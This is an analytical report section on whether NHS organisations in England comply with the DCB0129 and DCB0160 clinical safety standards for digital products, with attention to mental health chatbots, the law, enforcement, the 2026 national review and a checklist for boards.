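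## Whether the standards are followed and enforced

Most NHS organisations cannot produce the required safety documents for most of the software they use. The main evidence is a study by Oskrochi and colleagues, who sent Freedom of Information requests about digital products to every NHS trust and integrated care board in England in early 2025. (Integrated care boards plan and pay for local NHS services.) No national figure existed before the study, because no central body monitors whether organisations follow DCB0129 and DCB0160.

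### What the 2025 study found

The researchers wrote to 239 organisations: 187 provider trusts, 42 integrated care boards and 10 ambulance trusts. They asked how many digital health products each one used, and how many of these had safety case reports under both standards or only one. The researchers challenged the 36 organisations that claimed a legal exemption, and 13 of them then gave at least some answers. By June, 204 organisations had replied, and the 178 that gave a total reported 14,747 deployments between them. A product that 50 trusts use counts as 50 deployments, which is the right way to count because each trust needs its own DCB0160 report.

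| Safety case reports held | Share | Deployments | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 17.3% | 1,612 | 9,292 |
| DCB0129 only | 8.7% | 746 | 8,560 |
| DCB0160 only | 4.6% | 415 | 9,014 |
| Neither | 70.1% | 5,982 | 8,536 |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some organisations answered only some of the questions, so each row has a different denominator. More importantly, organisations did not say how many of the other 5,455 deployments had both reports. The share with both would rise to 48% if all of them did and fall to 11% if none did. So if the replies were accurate, fewer than half of the deployments had both reports. The researchers' headline figure of more than 10,000 deployments without any documented assurance is less certain, because they counted 5,982 and extrapolated the rest.

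The median organisation had both reports for 25.6% of its products. This is higher than the 17.3% for all products combined because organisations with many products tended to do worse. For example, if one trust has both reports for five of its ten products and another has both for 20 of its 200, the average of the two trusts' rates is 30%, but only 12% of their combined products have both.

Thirteen organisations had both reports for every product they used, and 16 had both reports for none of their products. The largest of the 13 used 50 products, which suggests that a medium-sized trust can comply fully. But eight of the 13 were integrated care boards, which typically use only about three products.

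### What the figures mean for chatbots

The study covers all kinds of digital products and gives no separate figure for chatbots. It leaves out GP practices, social care, and the charities and companies that run some Talking Therapies services.

Chatbots may be more likely than the average system to have the supplier's report. Several trusts said their undocumented systems were older than the standards or than their own safety process, which one trust began only in 2022. That explanation would not apply to a chatbot bought in 2024. NICE also made DTAC approval, which includes DCB0129, a condition of using the two referral chatbots. The deploying organisation's own report was missing for about 78% of deployments, and there is less reason to expect chatbots to do better on this one. It should show who reads a chatbot's flags at weekends.

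A missing report does not prove that a product is unsafe, because the supplier may have written a good one that the trust never requested or filed. One organisation told the researchers that it does not ask for the DCB0129 report when buying software, because suppliers "should provide this by default", and that it does not record whether they have. However, a service without the report may not know which safety controls the supplier has left it to implement.

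Having both reports doesn't prove much either, because the researchers did not assess their quality and acknowledge that some safety cases are barely adapted templates or copies from other organisations.

The replies also depended on what each trust counted. Totals ranged from three products to 1,115, and one organisation thought only its "five core EPR systems" (electronic patient records) were in scope. A trust that counts only its largest systems will probably look more compliant than it is, because those systems are the most likely to have a safety case. But the researchers used the original standard's broad definition, which does not require a product to influence care in real time, so some of the products they counted may fall outside NHS Digital's later guidance on scope.

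The Digital Health Networks Clinical Safety Officer Council, a professional group, argued in 2024 that systems that have run for years without trouble are probably lower risk. Oskrochi and colleagues reply that serious faults can stay hidden for years. Errors in one GP system's version of QRISK2, a calculator for the risk of heart disease and stroke, lasted from 2009 to 2016 and affected at least 260,000 people. The researchers' argument seems stronger for a chatbot, because there is so little sign when a patient has been missed.

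Two of the four researchers, Oskrochi and Grimes, sell clinical safety services, so they could gain if trusts did more of this work. They declared this interest, and the organisations themselves supplied the figures. The full dataset is not public because the results could damage reputations, but each organisation's reply should be available in its disclosure log. Anyone can also ask a trust for the safety case report on its chatbot, and the trust normally has 20 working days to respond.

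### Why compliance is low

The same researchers published a second analysis in *BMJ Innovations* in August 2026, using the written comments from their survey and new figures on staffing. BMJ Group, the journal's publisher, summarises four causes: people understand the standards poorly, governance is immature, assurance processes do not work well, and organisations add the clinical safety officer's role to existing jobs. Its totals of 211 replies and 14,848 products are slightly higher than those in the first paper, presumably because more replies had arrived.

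Trusts reported an average of 1.3 full-time equivalent clinical safety officers, and integrated care boards reported 0.4. The comments suggested that these figures were too high, because most officers had other duties. Another 22 organisations could not say how much time anyone spent on the standards, and 11 had given the role to a senior leader such as the chief nurse, who has the authority to delay a launch but probably lacks the time to read a hazard log.

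The average trust in the first study used 107 products, or about 82 for each full-time officer. If a local assessment took five days (an assumption), an officer working 220 days a year could complete 44. Assessing all 82 products once would take nearly two years, with no time for incidents or updates, even if a chatbot changed every few weeks.

Some organisations did not seem to understand what clinical safety is. A few refused to answer the survey, citing exemptions meant for preventing crime or protecting health and safety. Clinicians are often unaware of their duties too. *The NHS's digital blind spot* (Grimes and Oskrochi, 2025) describes how a letter from NHS England about AI note-taking tools revealed that many clinicians did not know what the law required.

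Training is also short. Oskrochi and colleagues put it at nine to 12 hours, much of it spent alone on online modules. They argue that an officer needs enough confidence to challenge senior people during a purchase or a rushed development, which is hard for someone with little experience.

A white paper by the Clinical Safety Officer Council, published by Digital Health (2025), reports that lack of funding and pressure to finish quickly can lead to a "tick-box" approach. The council's chair, Ben Jeeves, called the 2025 findings "alarming but not surprising" in Digital Health News' *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance*. He expects the gap to remain unless the number of clinical safety officers grows with the amount of technology.

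### What the law requires now

Oskrochi and colleagues call the standards legal requirements. NHS England's page *Clinical risk management standards* similarly states that compliance "is mandatory" under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. But NHS England's supporting information for the 2026 consultation says that organisations must "have regard to" the current versions, which is a weaker duty.

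Both standards were issued under section 250 of that Act, which allows the Health Secretary or NHS England to publish information standards. Parliament has strengthened the section twice:

| In force | Who is covered | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Under the 2012 Act | Public bodies, and others providing care under contract to them | Have regard to the standard |
| From 7 July 2025 | Public bodies, and private providers that must register with the CQC | Comply with the standard, unless it is waived |
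| From 5 February 2026 | IT providers as well | Comply with the standard, unless it is waived |

The weaker duty to "pay regard" to standards almost certainly still applies to the 2018 versions, although the current wording of section 250, taken alone, seems to support the researchers. Subsection 6A, in the part of the Act titled *Health and adult social care services*, requires anyone to whom a standard applies to comply with it, and NHS England lists the 2018 version of DCB0160 as an active standard under section 250. However, the *Health and Care Act 2022* (2022), which introduced this stronger duty, came into force together with a separate provision that presumably preserves the old duty for older standards. BIVDA's *NHS* (2025), a notice from the trade association for diagnostics companies, explains that providers need only "pay regard" to earlier standards until they are revoked or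 republished, which agrees with NHS England's account.

Under that duty, a trust may well have acted lawfully if it considered DCB0160, decided to depart from one clause for its chatbot and recorded a good reason. A trust that launched the chatbot without anyone looking at the standard has not had regard to it. Many of the organisations with neither report would therefore struggle to show that they had met even the weaker duty. But the law firm Mills & Reeve points out that the 2012 Act provided no consequences for failing to comply.

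### How the stronger powers could work

The Department of Health and Social Care acknowledged in its impact assessment, *Health and Care Act (HCA) 2022 Section 95 Open Information Standards* (2025), that without binding standards it was "unable to monitor and enforce compliance" with the old duty. Only 42% of the health and care providers it sampled complied with core information standards. That figure is mostly about how organisations record and share data, so it should not be read as a result for clinical safety.

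Once a standard is binding, the Health Secretary can require an organisation to hand over records that show whether it complies. NHS trusts must comply as a condition of their provider licence, according to NHS England's *Legislative changes and mandatory Information Standards*, and private providers could face financial penalties.

The change for IT providers may matter more for chatbots, because DCB0129 currently applies to suppliers mainly through their customers' contracts. *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* (2026) brought the change into force. An IT provider is anyone who markets or supplies technology for health or adult social care in England, "whether for payment or free of charge", so the duty would also apply to a company offering a free pilot. The definition might also cover the developer of a language model that a chatbot company rents,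 if the developer offers the model for use in healthcare. A revised standard would have to specify whether it applied to such developers.

According to HCR Law's *HealthTech regulation* (2026), the Health Secretary could order a supplier suspected of breaking a standard to comply and provide evidence within 28 days, or publish a statement of the suspicion after giving the supplier a chance to respond. Publicity could seriously threaten a small company that sells only to the NHS, but neither measure would protect patients quickly. In 28 days, about 28 patients who needed same-day contact would use the example service's chatbot. The service or the MHRA would still need to act on a dangerous fault.

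None of this is likely to affect a chatbot until NHS England or the Health Secretary reissues the two standards. The opposition spokesperson raised the same problem about the standard on accessible information in the debate recorded in Hansard's *Draft Health and Social Care Information Standards (Procedure) Regulations 2025* (2025). If old standards have to be revised before they become binding, patients benefit later.

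A binding duty may also achieve less than people hope. The Department of Health and Social Care estimated that legislation would add 14% to compliance with information standards, compared with 5% from guidance alone. If compliance with the clinical safety standards rose by a similar amount, most products would still lack one or both reports. Changing the duty from "have regard to" to "must comply" would not give more staff time to a trust with one part-time officer and 107 products.

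Someone also has to check compliance, and the researchers want the CQC to do it. They also want compliance to count in the NHS Oversight Framework, which NHS England uses to judge how organisations perform. In the parliamentary debate, the opposition asked whether the CQC had the capacity, given its recent problems. The minister replied that it had new leadership and that safety was within its remit, but did not really say whether it had the capacity. An inspector could at least ask to see the two safety case reports for one product that patients use directly. That would take a few minutes, and trusts would soon learn to have the reports ready, but an inspector would need more time to judge their quality.

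### The national review

NHS England held 11 focus groups between January and July 2025 with suppliers, care providers, clinical safety officers and other experts. All of them wanted the standards to remain mandatory, and they consistently described current compliance checks as insufficient. They asked for better tracking, clearer consequences and a link to inspections. They also found gaps in how the standards deal with AI governance, interacting systems, digital inclusion, modern software development and monitoring after launch.

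The review has moved more slowly than planned. Digital Health News' *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review* said that the focus groups would shape proposed revisions to DCB0129, which the public would then comment on. The consultation that ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026 instead contained 41 questions and no draft standard. One question invited respondents to write replacement wording. NHS England has promised to publish a report on the responses and its proposed approach, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have done so.

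NHS England asked whether the implementation guidance should cover AI, but it put this question in the part of the consultation about guidance and support. This is a little worrying because it expects any changes to the requirements themselves to come mainly from a different part. Respondents could have proposed AI requirements there, under a general question about what was missing. But if NHS England follows its own structure, suppliers might have a binding duty to assess hazards and only optional advice on how to test a language model. Guidance is easier to update as models change, so it suits the detailed methods. The basic duties, such as retesting when the model changes and stating how often the chatbot misses patients at risk, would be safer as requirements.

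**Risk tiers.** The focus groups widely supported varying the requirements by level of risk, much as device law does. The consultation asked about this, giving the example of fewer requirements for lower-risk products, but did not propose any tiers. The idea makes sense because officers have so little time, and time spent on a room-booking system is not available for a chatbot that talks to suicidal patients.

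It is hard to decide which chatbots belong in which tier. If the tiers followed device classes, Wysa's assistant and many generative support chatbots would probably fall into the lowest one, because they are in Class I or likely to be. NICE's description of the referral chatbots as low risk could put them in the lowest tier too. It would be safer to base the tier on the worst realistic harm if the product fails and nobody notices. Any chatbot that invites patients to describe their mental health would then be in the highest tier, whatever its device class.

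The consultation also asked how to treat older systems, and one option was to relax the requirements for products that are "proven in-use". This may be reasonable for software whose faults are obvious to staff, such as label-printing software that produces blank labels. The requirements should not be relaxed for a chatbot unless someone has checked the patients it did not flag.

### Central or local assessment

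Each deploying organisation judges the supplier's evidence for itself. A national body could do some of this once for everyone. NHS England has a clinical safety team, but according to its *Digital clinical safety strategy* the team is mainly responsible for NHS England's own programmes, so this would be new work and would require more staff.

The best argument for central assessment is that a national body could obtain evidence that a small service cannot, such as how often a referral chatbot misses patients at risk. A supplier could refuse to give that figure to a single Talking Therapies service, but it could hardly refuse a body whose approval it needed to sell to the NHS. The national body could also employ people who know how to test a classifier or a language model, which few trusts can afford to do.

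Assessing the software centrally would also save time. Suppose a thorough assessment takes ten days, six for the software and four for the local service. Fifty services working separately would need 500 days. If a central team spent 60 days examining the software much more carefully, and each service spent four days on its own arrangements, the total would be 260 days. These numbers are invented, but the saving would be large for any product that many services use.

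Central assessment has its own risks. If the national team overlooked a hazard, every service would probably overlook it too. Approval could also be out of date within weeks if the supplier changed the language model. Busy managers might assume that national approval makes further checks unnecessary, just as they might remember that NICE called the referral chatbots "low risk" but forget that this judgement relied on a clinician.

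The researchers' 2026 analysis recommends combining central assessment with local risk management. EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps In NHS* explains that they recommend this because some risks depend on how an organisation introduces the technology. This seems right for chatbots. A national body is better placed to judge whether the software recognises a disclosure of suicidal thoughts, but only the service can know whether anyone will phone the patient on a Saturday. The local assessment should therefore remain compulsory, but it could be much shorter and cover only local matters.

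In 2025, Oskrochi and colleagues proposed a public database of suppliers' safety case reports, which would be a useful first step. A service could read a product's report before speaking to a salesperson and compare it with the reports for rival products. Suppliers might object that their reports reveal commercial secrets or make their products look dangerous. The second objection has some force, because an honest supplier that lists 40 hazards could look worse than a careless one that lists five, so buyers would need to understand that a short hazard log is usually a bad sign.

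The 2026 powers also allow an accreditation scheme for IT providers, which could become a form of central assessment. The scheme needs further regulations, and HCR Law reported in July that these were "nowhere in sight".

### A checklist for boards and commissioners

A board member or commissioner does not need technical training to find out whether anyone has used a safety case. These eight requests should be enough for a first judgement:

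| Ask to see | Good sign | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| The software version in both safety case reports | It matches the chatbot on the website today | It is out of date, or the report does not give one |
| The hazard log entry for a suicidal patient whom the chatbot does not flag | It names this service's queue, waiting time and staff | It says "incorrect triage", or gives another service's opening hours |
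| The test of risk detection | It gives the number of true cases and the number missed | It gives a single accuracy figure, or tests diagnosis instead |
| The controls that the supplier left to the service | Each has a named owner and a time limit | Nobody has a list |
| Last month's times from message to phone call | Nights, weekends and the longest wait appear separately | There is only an average |
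| Patients the chatbot has missed since launch | Staff looked for them, found some and updated the log | The total is zero because nobody reads unflagged referrals |
| The officer's recommendation and top management's authorisation | Both are dated before launch, with any reservations | The signatures came later, or the officer has left and nobody has taken over |
| Something that changed because of the safety work | A delayed launch, a removed feature or an extra shift | Nobody can think of an example |

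The third and fifth requests are probably the most revealing, because their answers are numbers that a service cannot copy from a template. If the service has no detection figure, the board should ask the supplier for one and decide whether to keep using the chatbot without it. For a fuller review, the board could use the tool for judging the quality of safety cases that Oskrochi and Grimes published in 2026.

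A board should ask for these documents at a few days' notice, because a service given a month could write them for the meeting. A service that has been using its safety case will already have them.
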